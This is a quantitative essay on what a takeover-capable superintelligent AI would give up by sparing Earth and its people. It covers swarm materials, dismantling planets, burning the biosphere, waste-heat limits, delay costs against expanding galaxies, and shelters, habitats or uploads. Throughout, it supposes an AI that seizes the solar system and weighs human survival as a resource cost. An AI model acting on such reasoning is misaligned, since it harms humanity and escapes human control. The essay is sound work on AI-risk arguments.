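The rocky planets, moons and small bodies other than Earth could supply 78 kilograms per square metre at Mercury's distance from the Sun if half their mass is usable. That is 20 times the reference design and equivalent to a layer of solid iron one centimetre thick. The AI would therefore run short of matter at that distance only if it built a very heavy swarm. The limit is tighter farther out, because the same mass has to cover a larger sphere. Wright notes that a shell one centimetre thick at Earth's distance would take roughly an Earth mass. This holds for a material about twice as dense as water, and the same shell in iron would take 3.7 Earth masses (own calculation).

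Habitats need far more matter than collectors. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* assumes a structure something like the wall of a building, with a mass of about 1,000 kilograms per square metre. At Earth's distance from the Sun, a complete sphere of this kind would need 47 Earth masses, so the builder would have to take apart the giant planets. Earth would contribute about 2 percent of the total (own calculation).

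Computers fall in between. A dense rack of AI servers today draws very roughly 100 watts per kilogram. At that rate, computers that used all the reference design's electricity would weigh 1.3 × 10²⁴ kilograms, four times as much as Mercury but about a quarter as much as Venus. An AI might prefer slower hardware that wastes less energy on each operation. If that hardware drew one watt per kilogram, it would weigh 21 times as much as Earth (own calculation).

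The colder an AI runs its computers, the larger the radiators it needs, and their size rises quickly because the heat a surface emits falls with the fourth power of its temperature. If flat radiators emit from both faces and weigh as much per square metre as the reference design's mirrors, shedding the Sun's whole output at 300 K would take about a quarter of Earth's mass. At 100 K it would take 81 times as much, or 22 Earth masses. Radiators made of the thin film would take only 14 percent of Earth's mass at 100 K (own calculation), though a film that thin may not be able to carry the heat.

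An AI that only wants to compute can also use its spare matter to build a larger and therefore colder sphere, but the gain is modest. In Wright's formula, the computing rate rises roughly with the square root of the sphere's radius. At a fixed weight per square metre, the radius rises with the square root of the mass, so four times the matter gives only about 1.4 times the computing. With half the matter in the rocky planets, moons and small bodies, an AI could build a complete sphere 2.39 AU from the Sun at the reference design's weight per square metre. Without Earth, the sphere would have to be 1.73 AU from the Sun and would compute about 16 percent less (own calculation).

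This is by far the largest loss from sparing Earth's matter in any of these cases, but it falls to between 0.3 and 0.4 percent if the AI can use the heavy elements in the giant planets. Either sphere would also surround Earth and overheat it, so an AI that spared the planet would have to lay out its computers differently. Wright found little or no advantage in nesting shells so that the outer ones run on the heat of the inner ones, so nesting would not give the AI much reason to want more matter either.

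Lighter construction would remove the shortage. According to *Dyson Spheres* (2020), sunlight starts to blow material away at about 0.8 grams per square metre. The paper gives a radius of 30 AU for a shell of Jupiter's mass at that density, but this appears to confuse square metres with square centimetres, and the correct radius is about 2,900 AU. Mercury alone could form a complete sphere 38 AU from the Sun at the same density, outside Neptune's orbit (own calculation). In any case, according to *Dyson Spheres*, builders would probably not go much below 100 K, mainly because the extra matter would bring too little benefit.

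Memory is different, because an AI can always store more with more matter. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a diamond made of two kinds of carbon atom, one for 0 and one for 1, could hold 5 × 10²² bits per gram. An AI that wanted as much storage as possible would lose capacity in proportion to the suitable matter it left alone. If it could use only the rocky bodies, leaving Earth alone could reduce its capacity by around half.

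### The energy to take planets apart

To take a planet apart completely, an AI has to lift every piece of it against the gravity of the rest. For a planet of uniform density, the energy required is

E = 3GM² / 5R

where G is the gravitational constant, M the planet's mass and R its radius. For Mercury this gives Armstrong and Sandberg's figure of 1.80 × 10³⁰ joules. The table lists the result for other bodies, first as a period of the Sun's entire output and then as the time the reference design would need with a tenth of its usable power (own calculation).

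| Body | Energy (J) | Time at the Sun's full output | Time with a tenth of the swarm's usable power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Moon | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 5 minutes | 2.7 hours |
| Mercury | 1.8 × 10³⁰ | 1.3 hours | 39 hours |
| Mars | 4.9 × 10³⁰ | 3.5 hours | 4.4 days |
| Venus | 1.6 × 10³² | 4.7 days | 142 days |
| Earth | 2.2 × 10³² | 6.8 days | 203 days |
| Uranus | 1.2 × 10³⁴ | 1 year | 30 years |
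| Neptune | 1.7 × 10³⁴ | 1.4 years | 42 years |
| Saturn | 2.2 × 10³⁵ | 18 years | 550 years |
| Jupiter | 2.1 × 10³⁶ | 171 years | 5,100 years |

Planets are denser towards the centre, so taking one apart requires more energy than if its density were uniform. For Earth, the difference is about 11 percent, which brings the total to seven and a half days of the Sun's output.

Dyson estimated that taking Jupiter apart and rearranging it would require 10³⁷ joules, or 800 years of solar output, which is about five times the result of the formula. He gave this as a round number, without listing what it included. The difference leaves room for machinery that wastes most of its power.

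An AI with a finished swarm would have enough energy to dismantle Earth within seven months, if it could also get rid of the heat. But Venus has 82 percent as much mass and takes less energy per kilogram to dismantle. After Venus, the obvious next sources are Uranus and Neptune. Together they hold at least 25 Earth masses of heavy elements, and each kilogram of those takes about five times as much energy to obtain as a kilogram of Earth. The heavy elements in Jupiter take several hundred times as much (own calculation). An AI that left Earth alone and later ran out of rock would therefore mainly need more time to get a substitute. Dismantling Uranus with a tenth of the swarm's usable power would take 30 years.

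### Earth as fuel

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting the sunlight that falls on a square metre in a day, though he says he has not checked the calculation for years.

Living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, by a widely used estimate, and burning biomass releases roughly 40 megajoules per kilogram of carbon. The whole biosphere would then yield 2.2 × 10²² joules, or 43 megajoules per square metre of Earth's surface. Sunlight reaching the ground averages about 185 watts per square metre, or 16 megajoules a day. For the planet as a whole, the biosphere therefore holds 2.7 times the energy of a day's sunlight, not ten times.

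Most of the carbon, however, is in land plants. The ratio is between seven and eight for an average square metre of land, so Soares's figure is about right for land. The ratio might reach 50 in a dense tropical forest. A square metre of ocean would yield about as much energy as an hour of sunlight (own calculation).

The biosphere holds about as much energy as the world now uses in 37 years, which would be valuable to an AI just starting to grow. An AI with a complete swarm would collect that much from the Sun in 57 millionths of a second. Christiano called the biosphere a rounding error in his reply to Soares, and for this later stage he is clearly right. But Soares's argument does not require the amount to be large. He asks only whether the AI would get more energy from the biosphere than it would use to collect it.

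Nuclear fuel would yield far more energy. Drescher estimates that the oceans hold 4.6 × 10¹⁶ kilograms of deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen that fusion reactors would burn. Fusing all of it would release 1.6 × 10³¹ joules, about half a day of solar output. The uranium and thorium in the continental crust would provide roughly another half-day, but only if the AI first converted most of it into fissile material in reactors. Otherwise, it could use only uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Drescher says this would reduce the crust's yield about a hundredfold. Thorium is about four times as common as uranium in the crust, so the reduced yield is probably even smaller, around one minute of solar output (own calculation).

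Earth's nuclear fuel could supply about a day of the Sun's output, which is small next to the five billion years the Sun has left. But the sunlight that falls on Earth takes about six million years to add up to as much energy (own calculation). An AI that planned less than six million years ahead, and lost only that sunlight, would give up more energy by leaving the fuel unused than by letting the sunlight through.

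Only about one hydrogen atom in 6,700 in seawater is deuterium, so in principle the AI could extract the deuterium and put the water back. But burning the fuel quickly on Earth would overheat the planet. Drescher calculates that waste heat equal to 1 percent of Earth's sunlight would warm the planet by about 0.7 °C, and at that rate the ocean's deuterium would last nearly 300 million years. To use it faster, the AI would have to carry the fuel away from Earth. Pumping the entire ocean through machinery would also harm marine life.

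Jupiter has over a million times as much deuterium as Earth's oceans. Fusing it would release as much energy as the Sun emits in about 1,700 years, twice the energy Dyson allowed for taking Jupiter apart (own calculation). An AI that can fuse deuterium on this scale has little need for Earth's.

Armstrong and Sandberg mention, and set aside, the possibility of some exotic way to turn matter directly into energy. If the conversion were perfect, Earth's mass would yield as much energy as the Sun puts out in 44 million years. The same method would work on any other matter, including the Sun's, so Earth would add only about three parts in a million to the fuel available from the Sun.

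### The comparison with national parks

In another exchange under Yudkowsky's post, one commenter imagined a future AI reproaching people for setting aside only occasional scraps of low-value land as national parks. A second replied that Earth is probably no larger a share of the planets' mass than national parks are of Earth's land, so sparing Earth would not require the AI to be more generous than people already are.

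The second commenter is right by a wide margin on raw mass. The LessWrong post *the conservation ethic in ai 2040* puts natural preserves, a broader category than national parks, at 18.43 percent of the globe. That is about 80 times Earth's share of the planets' mass.

A third commenter objected that land should count according to its economic productivity, because people tend to protect mountains, deserts and ice that they would not have farmed or built on anyway. Others pointed out that protected land is unproductive partly because the law forbids building on it, and that a number of American parks are close to big cities, where the land would be valuable.

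The objection is sound, and it weakens the comparison more than the commenters noticed. Weighting by usefulness makes the parks count for less and Earth count for more, because most of the planets' mass is hydrogen and helium. Earth holds 1.2 to 1.6 percent of the heavy elements in the planets, still well below 18 percent. But for an AI that needs rock within a few decades, Earth's share is close to half, and few countries have given up half of their good land for conservation. For an AI with a thin-film swarm, Earth's matter would be worth little, because the asteroid belt or a layer of Mercury would cover all its needs.

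## What a delay to spare Earth would cost

Even if an AI leaves Earth's matter unused, keeping the planet habitable may slow its industrial growth. Christiano and Greenblatt both expect the AI to lose more from this delay than from the sunlight it leaves for Earth.

### Two guesses at the delay

In a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion more resources by killing humans. He said it was complicated to estimate how much keeping Earth livable would delay the AI, but guessed "more like a month than a year". On views like MIRI's, which he finds implausible, he thought the delay would be hours or days.

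Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. He says AIs would probably lose well under a billionth of the resources they will eventually be able to reach. Both men estimate the number of months by judgement, and neither shows a model or calculation for it.

Sparing Earth could delay an AI by limiting how fast it industrialises. Christiano thinks the by-products of rapid industrialisation would wreck Earth's climate, and he finds this danger more important and more plausible than the one from a Dyson sphere. It would also come sooner, while the AI's industry was still mostly on Earth. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* also says that an AI that refuses to use up Earth loses time, during which galaxies move out of its reach.

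### How much heat Earth can take

Heat is the easiest by-product to calculate and the hardest to avoid. Nearly all the energy an industry uses ends up as heat, which a planet can shed only by becoming warmer. Drescher underestimates this warming, giving 0.7 °C for waste heat equal to 1 percent of Earth's sunlight (about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ watts).

Spread over the whole surface, that heat comes to 3.4 watts per square metre. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give a formula for the warming that compares this with the sunlight Earth absorbs, which is 240 watts per square metre:

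ΔT = 288 K × [(1 + 3.4/240)^(1/4) − 1] ≈ 1.0 K

Drescher's 0.7 °C comes out only if Earth reflects nothing and absorbs the full 340 watts (own calculation).

Even the 1 °C estimate leaves out the feedbacks from ice and water vapour. Balbi and Lingam compared their formula with climate simulations of heat released in the United States and western Europe. For 1.2 watts per square metre, the formula gave 0.36 °C of warming and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. This is a rough test because wind carries heat out of the region that releases it. The experiments with a dimmed Sun suggest a stronger response, about 1.5 °C for each percent of absorbed sunlight. At that rate, Drescher's 1 percent would warm Earth by about 2 °C.

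The table applies the same rate to larger amounts of heat and compares them with today's energy use of 1.9 × 10¹³ watts (own calculation). Balbi and Lingam take the limits of 6 and 12 °C from earlier research.

| Added heat, as a share of sunlight | Warming | Multiple of today's energy use | Doublings from today | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3% | 0.6 °C | 27 | 4.7 | Matches Earth's present energy imbalance |
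| 1% | 2 °C | 92 | 6.5 | Comparable to severe global warming |
| 2.8% | 6 °C | 260 | 8 | Biodiversity may collapse if the warming is quick |
| 5.6% | 12 °C | 520 | 9 | Large areas become too hot for people and most other mammals |

The last row is probably optimistic, because in some climate models a runaway greenhouse starts at about 4 percent. If the ceiling is 1 percent, industry on Earth can double today's energy use six and a half times. Raising the ceiling to the 12 °C limit would allow only two and a half more doublings.

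How long those doublings last depends on how fast the economy grows. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) finds that world energy use grew by 2.1 percent a year between 1964 and 2024, and that electricity use has recently grown by 2.9 percent. AI's electricity use has grown by 15 percent a year over the last five years, though it was only 1.5 percent of the world's electricity use in 2024.

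A fully automated economy could grow much faster. On the podcast of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, the physicist Damon Binder estimated that an economy with free labour would double about once a year, even on conservative assumptions. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss a case for doubling every week.

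| Growth of total energy use | Time to reach 1% of sunlight | Time to reach the 12 °C limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.1% a year | 210 years | 290 years |
| 2.9% a year | 160 years | 220 years |
| 15% a year | 30 years | 42 years |
| Doubling every year | 6.5 years | 9 years |
| Doubling every week | 6.5 weeks | 9 weeks |

By my calculation, an AI economy that started at today's energy use and doubled every week would produce a dangerous level of heat in less than two months.

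The AI could raise the ceiling somewhat. If it dimmed Earth's sunlight by 4 percent, industry could release an extra 9.6 watts per square metre with no extra warming, allowing nearly two more doublings. Solar panels on the ground would also help. Balbi and Lingam point out that most of the sunlight panels collect would have heated Earth anyway, so perfectly black panels add only 30 percent of the power they absorb as extra heat. A panel that turns a third of the light into electricity therefore adds 0.9 watts of heat for each useful watt. An equally efficient fusion plant would add three, so switching to panels would also allow nearly two more doublings (own calculation).

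### From a heat ceiling to a delay

Even an AI that cared nothing for Earth would soon have to move its industry into space. Drescher says that releasing 1 percent of the Sun's output on Earth would destroy the surface within days. That much heat could evaporate the oceans in about 16 minutes (own calculation). Getting from the 1 percent ceiling to the Sun's whole output takes 38 doublings, and most of them have to happen away from Earth.

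What the AI gives up is the chance to do a few more of those doublings on Earth. Nachtrieb and Smith set their own heat limit at the point where the surface reaches 100 °C. By their formula, that takes seven or eight more doublings than the 1 percent ceiling. Suppose a careless AI does seven extra doublings on Earth and a careful one does the same seven in space. The careful AI then finishes later by

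delay = 7 × (doubling time in space − doubling time on Earth)

If industry grows as fast in space as on Earth, the delay is zero.

The main limit on growth in the reference design is the five years it takes to process and place each batch. The table shows how fast industry in space would double if the AI shortened that step (own calculation from the design's growth equation).

| Time to process and place a batch | Doubling time in space | Delay if Earth's economy doubles yearly | Delay if Earth's economy doubles weekly |
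| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | 8.5 months | None | 4.8 years |
| 1 year | 10 weeks | None | 1.2 years |
| 1 month | 12 days | None | About 1 month |

Christiano's figure of a month is plausible on these numbers, but so is no delay at all. The delay of nearly five years assumes an AI that can double its factories on Earth in a week but needs five years to turn rock into mirrors, which seems unlikely.

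The delay could be longer if a careless AI boiled off the oceans as coolant. If its economy doubled every week, evaporating all the water could absorb the heat from about 21 doublings beyond the ceiling instead of seven (own calculation). That would roughly triple the delays in the table's last column, if the AI could keep the steam from smothering its machines.

Launching enough equipment would be a minor problem. If the AI used a tenth of its power at the 1 percent ceiling for launches and wasted none of it, it could lift about 2,800 tonnes off Earth every second. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan starts work on Mercury with a square kilometre of solar panels, which would weigh about 3,900 tonnes at the reference design's weight per square metre (own calculation). Real launchers would waste a lot of power, and their exhaust might harm the atmosphere before their heat did. Pollution and the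 loss of land to factories could also slow a careful AI, and nobody seems to have estimated by how much.

### A delay measured against the Sun

The Sun has about five billion years left. If an AI plans to use its light for all of that time, starting a year late costs one part in five billion, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Leaving Earth its sunlight for the same period costs 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, as much as a delay of

4.53 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁹ years ≈ 2.3 years

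On this measure, the AI would lose only 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ from a month's delay, about a twenty-seventh of what it would lose by letting Earth keep its sunlight. A plain gap at Mercury's distance, with nothing to catch the light that misses Earth, would lose it as much as a delay of 70,000 years (own calculation). For an AI that stayed in the solar system and had no preference for having things early, Christiano and Greenblatt would therefore be wrong that delay is the larger loss.

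With star lifting, the energy lost to a delay would be an even smaller share of the total. The Sun will fuse only a small part of its hydrogen before it dies, so an AI that took it apart and fused the rest in reactors would have far more energy. A year of wasted sunlight would then be about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ of the fuel (own calculation).

### Galaxies that move out of reach

Christiano and Greenblatt are right about an AI that wants to spread through the universe. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so nothing that leaves now can ever get beyond a certain distance, even at the speed of light. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts that distance at 16.5 billion light-years. *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (2013) gives 62.9 billion light-years as the total distance light can ever travel and 46.2 billion as the distance it has already travelled, which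 implies a similar limit of 16.7 billion.

About 20 billion galaxies lie within that limit, according to Ord. Measured against the galaxies, the limit moves inwards by about one light-year a year. Since volume depends on the cube of the radius, the share lost each year is

3 × 1 / (16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

Ord rounds this to one part in five billion, or about three galaxies a year. The Sun's remaining lifetime gives almost the same fraction, but this is a coincidence.

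| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
| --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 1 day | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 1 month | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1 year | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |

The last three rows are Ord's, and the others are this report's calculations. Christiano's range of a trillionth to a billionth corresponds to delays of two days to five and a half years, so his one-month delay falls within it. Greenblatt's "well under a billionth" also holds, because a one-year delay loses less than a fifth of a billionth. The 4.8-year delay loses just under a billionth.

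These shares are of a vastly larger total than the Sun's output, so they represent a greater loss even though they are smaller than the share of sunlight that Earth needs. Earth's light is less than a billionth of the output of one star. Ord notes that the galaxies moving out of reach take thousands of stars with them every second. An AI that could use those stars would lose more from a trillionth of a second of delay than from lighting Earth for five billion years (own calculation). This is why lost time accounts for most of the loss in Christiano's and Greenblatt's estimates but doesn't appear in Yudkowsky's, which counts only the Sun.

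A late start would also let the stars in every other galaxy burn unused for the length of the delay. If those stars had as much time left, on average, as the Sun, this would roughly double the loss.

Greenblatt later gave about a 35 percent chance that AIs would care enough of their own accord to use more than one part in ten billion of their resources to keep humans alive. By the galaxy measure, an AI would lose one part in ten billion of its resources by delaying about six and a half months (own calculation). An AI willing to give up only that share would accept the one-month delay that he and Christiano expect, but not a delay of a full year.

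Ord sees little reason to hurry. He argues that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster by one part in five billion, or raised the chance of reaching the launch date by as much. The speed gain could be even smaller, because the reachable volume depends on the cube of the speed. For a probe travelling close to the speed of light, an extra two centimetres per second would make up for a year's delay (own calculation). An AI that kept improving its probes during the delay might lose nothing.

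Slower probes hardly change the shares in the table. At a tenth of the speed of light, an AI could reach only a thousandth as many galaxies, but it would also lose them about a thousandth as fast, one about every 300 years instead of three a year.

Rival civilisations could increase the loss from a delay, though nobody has seen one. If rivals were expanding towards the AI at nearly the speed of light, each year of delay would move the border between them half a light-year towards the AI. With borders a billion light-years away on every side, the AI would lose 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ of its territory per year of delay, eight times the loss from the universe's expansion alone (own calculation).

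All these figures also assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Ord says the results would be roughly similar if dark energy weakened somewhat but the expansion kept accelerating. If the acceleration stopped, there might be no such limit, and a patient AI would have much less reason to mind a late start.

### An AI that prefers things sooner

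So far a year of resources has counted the same whenever it comes. Many people, and most economists' models of them, value what they get later at less than what they get now. An AI might do the same. If it discounts the future at a rate r per year, then putting everything off by a month reduces the total value by

1 − (1 + r)^(−1/12)

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* compares the Sun's output to a fortune of $170 billion, of which Earth's light would cost $77. The table calculates the loss from a delay at three rates and converts each loss to dollars on the same scale (own calculation).

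| Discount rate | Cost of a month's delay | Share of Arnault's fortune |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, counting lost galaxies | 1 part in 66 billion | $2.60 |
| 0.1% a year | 1 part in 12,000 | $14 million |
| 1% a year | 1 part in 1,200 | $140 million |
| 10% a year | 1 part in 126 | $1.3 billion |

Even at the lowest of these rates, an AI loses over five million times as much from the delay as a patient AI does. At 1 percent a year, it loses nearly two million times as much from a month's delay as from giving up Earth's share of sunlight, and about 60 times as much as from letting light escape through a plain gap.

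Greenblatt's exception for impatient AIs applies when a month's delay reduces the value of what the AI gains by much more than one part in a million. A discount rate of only 0.0012 percent a year is enough to reach one part in a million. At that rate, something 58,000 years away is worth half as much as the same thing today (own calculation). That is extraordinary patience by human standards, so the exception covers a very wide range of possible AIs.

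Impatience also changes which losses matter to the AI. If it discounts the future at 0.1 percent a year, resources that arrive in 10,000 years are worth about 1/22,000 as much to it as the same resources now. The nearest large galaxy is millions of light-years away, so such an AI would mind finishing its swarm late but would not care about distant galaxies. Greenblatt adds that very impatient AIs are less dangerous, because a takeover that took time would be worth less to them and they would be more willing to accept a deal with humans.

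A patient AI can be in the same position if it might lose everything before it has spread beyond the solar system. Suppose it faces a constant 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed by a rival or an accident, and becomes safe only once its probes have left. An extra month's delay reduces the value it can expect by about one part in 1,200, the same as discounting at 1 percent a year. Working more slowly could also make accidents less likely, in which case the lower risk might make up for the delay.

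### When another AI is also growing

An AI loses far more from a delay in the conflicts between AIs that worry Christiano most. He points out that a few days' delay barely affects the total that all the AIs can eventually get, but can greatly change one AI's share of it.

How much an AI would lose to a rival by pausing depends on how quickly they both double in size. Suppose two equally large AIs will divide everything in proportion to their size, and one stops growing for a month to protect Earth. If both normally double every year, its share falls from 50 percent to 48.6 percent. If both normally double every week, its rival becomes 20 times as large, and its share falls to less than 5 percent (own calculation). Very fast growth makes a month's delay seem short to an AI planning for billions of years, but it would make that delay ruinous in a race.

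Soares does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could more easily gain a decisive lead. Several AIs could also avoid the problem by agreeing to the same limit on heating Earth. If all slowed down equally, none would lose its share to the others, and patient AIs would again lose about one part in 66 billion from a month's delay.

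## Saving the planet or only its people

An AI that cared only whether people survived could let the planet become uninhabitable and give up far less of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. That is one part in 217,000 of the sunlight that falls on Earth and 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output. On the scale where Earth's sunlight costs Arnault $77, powering everyone's bodies costs 0.04 cents (own calculation).

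Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the figure in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, but argue that an AI would still need a reason to give up the resources. They make the same argument about Earth's sunlight.

Lighting the whole Earth is a wasteful way to supply the 100 watts each person needs from food, because the planet receives about 22 megawatts of sunlight per person (own calculation) and nearly all of it warms the planet instead of feeding anyone. But any rescue would take more than 800 gigawatts, since that figure includes only the energy in the food people eat.

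### Food, air and water

*Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev, 2026) gives a power budget for a sealed settlement of 1,000 people on another planet. A shelter on an Earth without sunlight or farmland would need much the same equipment.

| Use | Electricity per person |
| --- | --- |
| Lamps for crops | 6.7 kW |
| Taking water vapour out of the air | 2.1 kW |
| Treating air and water | 1.5 kW |
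| Food processing, homes, clinics and computers | 1.0 kW |
| Circulation for crops and living space | 0.5 kW |
| Total | 11.8 kW |

Lamps use the most power because crops turn so little light into food. Turyshev allows each person 50 square metres of crops, lit at 200 watts per square metre for 16 hours a day. A diet of 2,500 kilocalories a day provides 121 watts, or 1.8 percent of the lamps' average power. At the rate one experiment measured for wheat, 50 square metres of crops also release about 225 litres of water a day, which machines have to condense before the air becomes too humid.

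The total ranges from 7.3 to 27.2 kilowatts, depending on the amount of cropland and the brightness of the lamps. The allowances for treating air and water are engineering assumptions, since nobody has run a sealed habitat of this size. Among smaller trials, Lunar Palace 365, a 370-day experiment on the ground, recovered all its oxygen and the water its crew used, while Biosphere 2 lost oxygen to soil microbes and chemical reactions in the building.

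Supplying eight billion people with 11.8 kilowatts each would take 9.4 × 10¹³ watts, about five times the world's present energy use. Because the reference design turns a third of its sunlight into usable power, the AI would give up 7.4 × 10⁻¹³ of the Sun's output, or about three-quarters of a trillionth (own calculation).

Farms lit by sunlight would not save much. NASA's 1975 study of space settlements allowed 1,000 watts of light per square metre for farmland and 200 for residential areas. Given the study's area per person, each person would need up to 29 kilowatts of light, compared with the 35 kilowatts of sunlight needed to supply Turyshev's 11.8 kilowatts of electricity. Making food without plants might save more. A chemical process that turned a quarter of its electricity into food would need only about 480 watts per person (own calculation), but people would have to be willing to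 eat that food.

A far more spacious habitat would still use very little of the Sun's output. *Terraforming the dwarf planet* (2020) describes sunlit cylinders near Ceres that have 2,000 square metres of living area and give off 156 kilowatts of heat per resident. The table compares the options for eight billion people (own calculation).

| What the AI supplies | Power per person | Share of the Sun's output | Share of Arnault's fortune |
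| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy in food only | 100 W | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.04 cents |
| Sealed shelter with lamps | 11.8 kW of electricity | 7.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 13 cents |
| The same, also making its own replacement equipment | 19.5 kW of electricity | 1.2 × 10⁻¹² | 21 cents |
| Spacious sunlit habitat | 156 kW | 3.3 × 10⁻¹² | 55 cents |
| Earth's sunlight | 22 MW | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |

### Shelters on a ruined Earth

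If Earth froze, the shelters would need no extra power for heating, because all the power they use ends up as heat, and 11.8 kilowatts per person is more than enough to keep them warm. That heat would not warm the planet much, since it averages 0.18 watts per square metre of Earth's surface.

Sheltering people would be harder on a hot Earth. By a rough estimate, the surface would reach 61 °C if the planet received both sunlight and the swarm's infrared, not counting the effect of extra water vapour. At that temperature, heat pumps running at half the theoretical maximum efficiency would need about 4 kilowatts per person to move the shelter's heat outside. If the surface were as hot as Venus's, the pumps would need about 36 kilowatts per person and would have to withstand the conditions there (own calculation). Even then, the total would stay near three trillionths of the Sun's output.

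The equipment takes longer to supply than the power. Turyshev allows 30 tonnes per resident, half of it industrial machinery and vehicles, and about 135 megajoules of electricity to make each kilogram. Equipping eight billion people would take 3.2 × 10²² joules. People would still be living outside until the shelters were ready, so the AI's factories on Earth would have to keep their heat within safe limits. If the factories made only this equipment and released heat at no more than 1 percent of the power of the sunlight reaching Earth, the job would take about seven months. Leaving out the industrial machinery and vehicles, which the AI could provide centrally, would cut that to three and a half months (own calculation).

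An AI in a hurry could manufacture the equipment in space, or start with crude shelters and stored food. By Turyshev's figures, a person eats about 225 kilograms of dry food a year, which is far easier to supply than 50 square metres of crops grown under lamps.

Shelters on the surface also depend on the AI leaving the planet in place. Earth's atmosphere blocks nearly all the radiation from space. If the AI stripped it away, the shelters would need a cover of rock, which Turyshev calculates at about 6.3 tonnes per square metre for Mars. If the AI took Earth apart for its metal, everyone would have to live somewhere else.

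### Habitats in space

The NASA study's design, now known as the Stanford torus, is a wheel 1.8 kilometres across for 10,000 people. It turns once a minute, which presses residents against the outer rim with about their normal weight. *Human Needs in Space*, the chapter on requirements, gives each person 47 square metres of ground for living and 20 for farming. That is somewhat more room than people have in Manhattan. *A Tour of the Colony*, another chapter, lists what the parts weigh, and dividing the total by 10,000 gives the mass per person (own calculation).

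| Part | Mass per person |
| --- | --- |
| Radiation shield | 990 t |
| Shell, windows and other structure | 21 t |
| Soil and water | 26 t |
| Buildings, machinery and other contents | 27 t |
| Total, without air | 1,064 t |

Housing eight billion people would take 800,000 of these wheels, with a total mass of 8.5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. That is 1.4 billionths of Earth's mass, or a layer of rock six millimetres thick over its surface. A stony asteroid 18 kilometres across would contain enough material. Near the end of construction, the reference swarm gains that much mass every 1.7 seconds, although a habitat takes far more work per kilogram than a mirror (own calculation).

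Earth has 750 billion tonnes of matter for each person, and people use only the surface. The rest serves, in effect, to hold the air down and give things weight. A space habitat does this with walls and rotation. *Natural illumination solution for rotating space settlements* (2018) puts the shielding a settlement needs at about 10 tonnes per square metre of sunlit living area, roughly the mass of the air above each square metre of Earth. A planet like Earth needs a million times more mass per square metre of surface.

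Nearly all the mass of the Stanford torus is shielding, as is common in such designs. According to *Design Limits on Large Space Stations* (2024), a small station's shield weighs 100 to 1,000 times as much as the structure inside it, and a large station's only about ten times as much. Larger habitats have less outer surface per resident. In *Shielded dumbbell L5 settlement* (2020), mass per person falls with the cube root of the population, so a habitat for ten times as many people needs less than half as much mass per person. Mass per person stops falling once holding the spinning habitat together takes thicker walls than shielding does.

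At the other extreme, habitats with 2,000 square metres per person, at 10 tonnes per square metre, would need 1.6 × 10¹⁷ kilograms of material for everyone, which is still less than a ten-thousandth of the asteroid belt's mass (own calculation). The commenter who thought a slightly caring AI would still take Earth apart also doubted that it would provide space habitats, because air, food and shelter would by then be "complex expensive artifacts". They would certainly be complex, but they would take a much smaller share of the AI's resources than keeping the planet would.

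Lifting everyone off Earth would take about a month if factories on Earth stayed within the 1 percent heat limit and put a tenth of their power into perfectly efficient launchers. This assumes one tonne per person, including the cabin (own calculation).

Safety is a bigger worry than mass. Turyshev's example target is a 99 percent chance that a habitat gets through a century without a catastrophe, which allows a risk of one in 10,000 per year. With 800,000 habitats, about 80 would fail every year, killing 800,000 people a year if nobody escaped (own calculation). Turyshev calculates that showing from experience alone that habitats are this safe would take about 30,000 habitat-years without a catastrophe. He also says it is unknown whether people can have healthy children after a lifetime in low gravity and space radiation. The NASA design avoids the gravity problem by spinning, and an AI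 could build thicker radiation shields.

### Uploads

Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, thinks preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources an AI can eventually reach. He thinks keeping people physically alive without preserving Earth would take less, probably well under a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads, which are computer emulations of particular people's brains, would in his view need the least, and might take a trillionth or less.

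Greenblatt's fractions are shares of all the galaxies the AI could reach, though they resemble the shares of sunlight that Earth (about half a billionth) and sealed shelters (about a trillionth) take. Almost all of the loss comes from delay, while the AI either builds shelters and moves people in or scans people for upload before its industry kills them. In the comments he called these two delays comparable, so his middle and bottom estimates may be close together. A delay of about two days would lose a trillionth of the reachable galaxies. If all growth stopped during the scanning, the AI would have to scan 46,000 people a second to finish in that time (own calculation).

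One commenter doubted that keeping people physically alive could take only a thousand times the resources that uploads would, since each new generation would need support while stored copies need almost nothing. Greenblatt replied that the upkeep hardly matters, because giving humanity an entire star would use far less than 10⁻²⁰ of all galactic resources. His estimate is right, since one star among 20 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each is 5 × 10⁻²² of the total.

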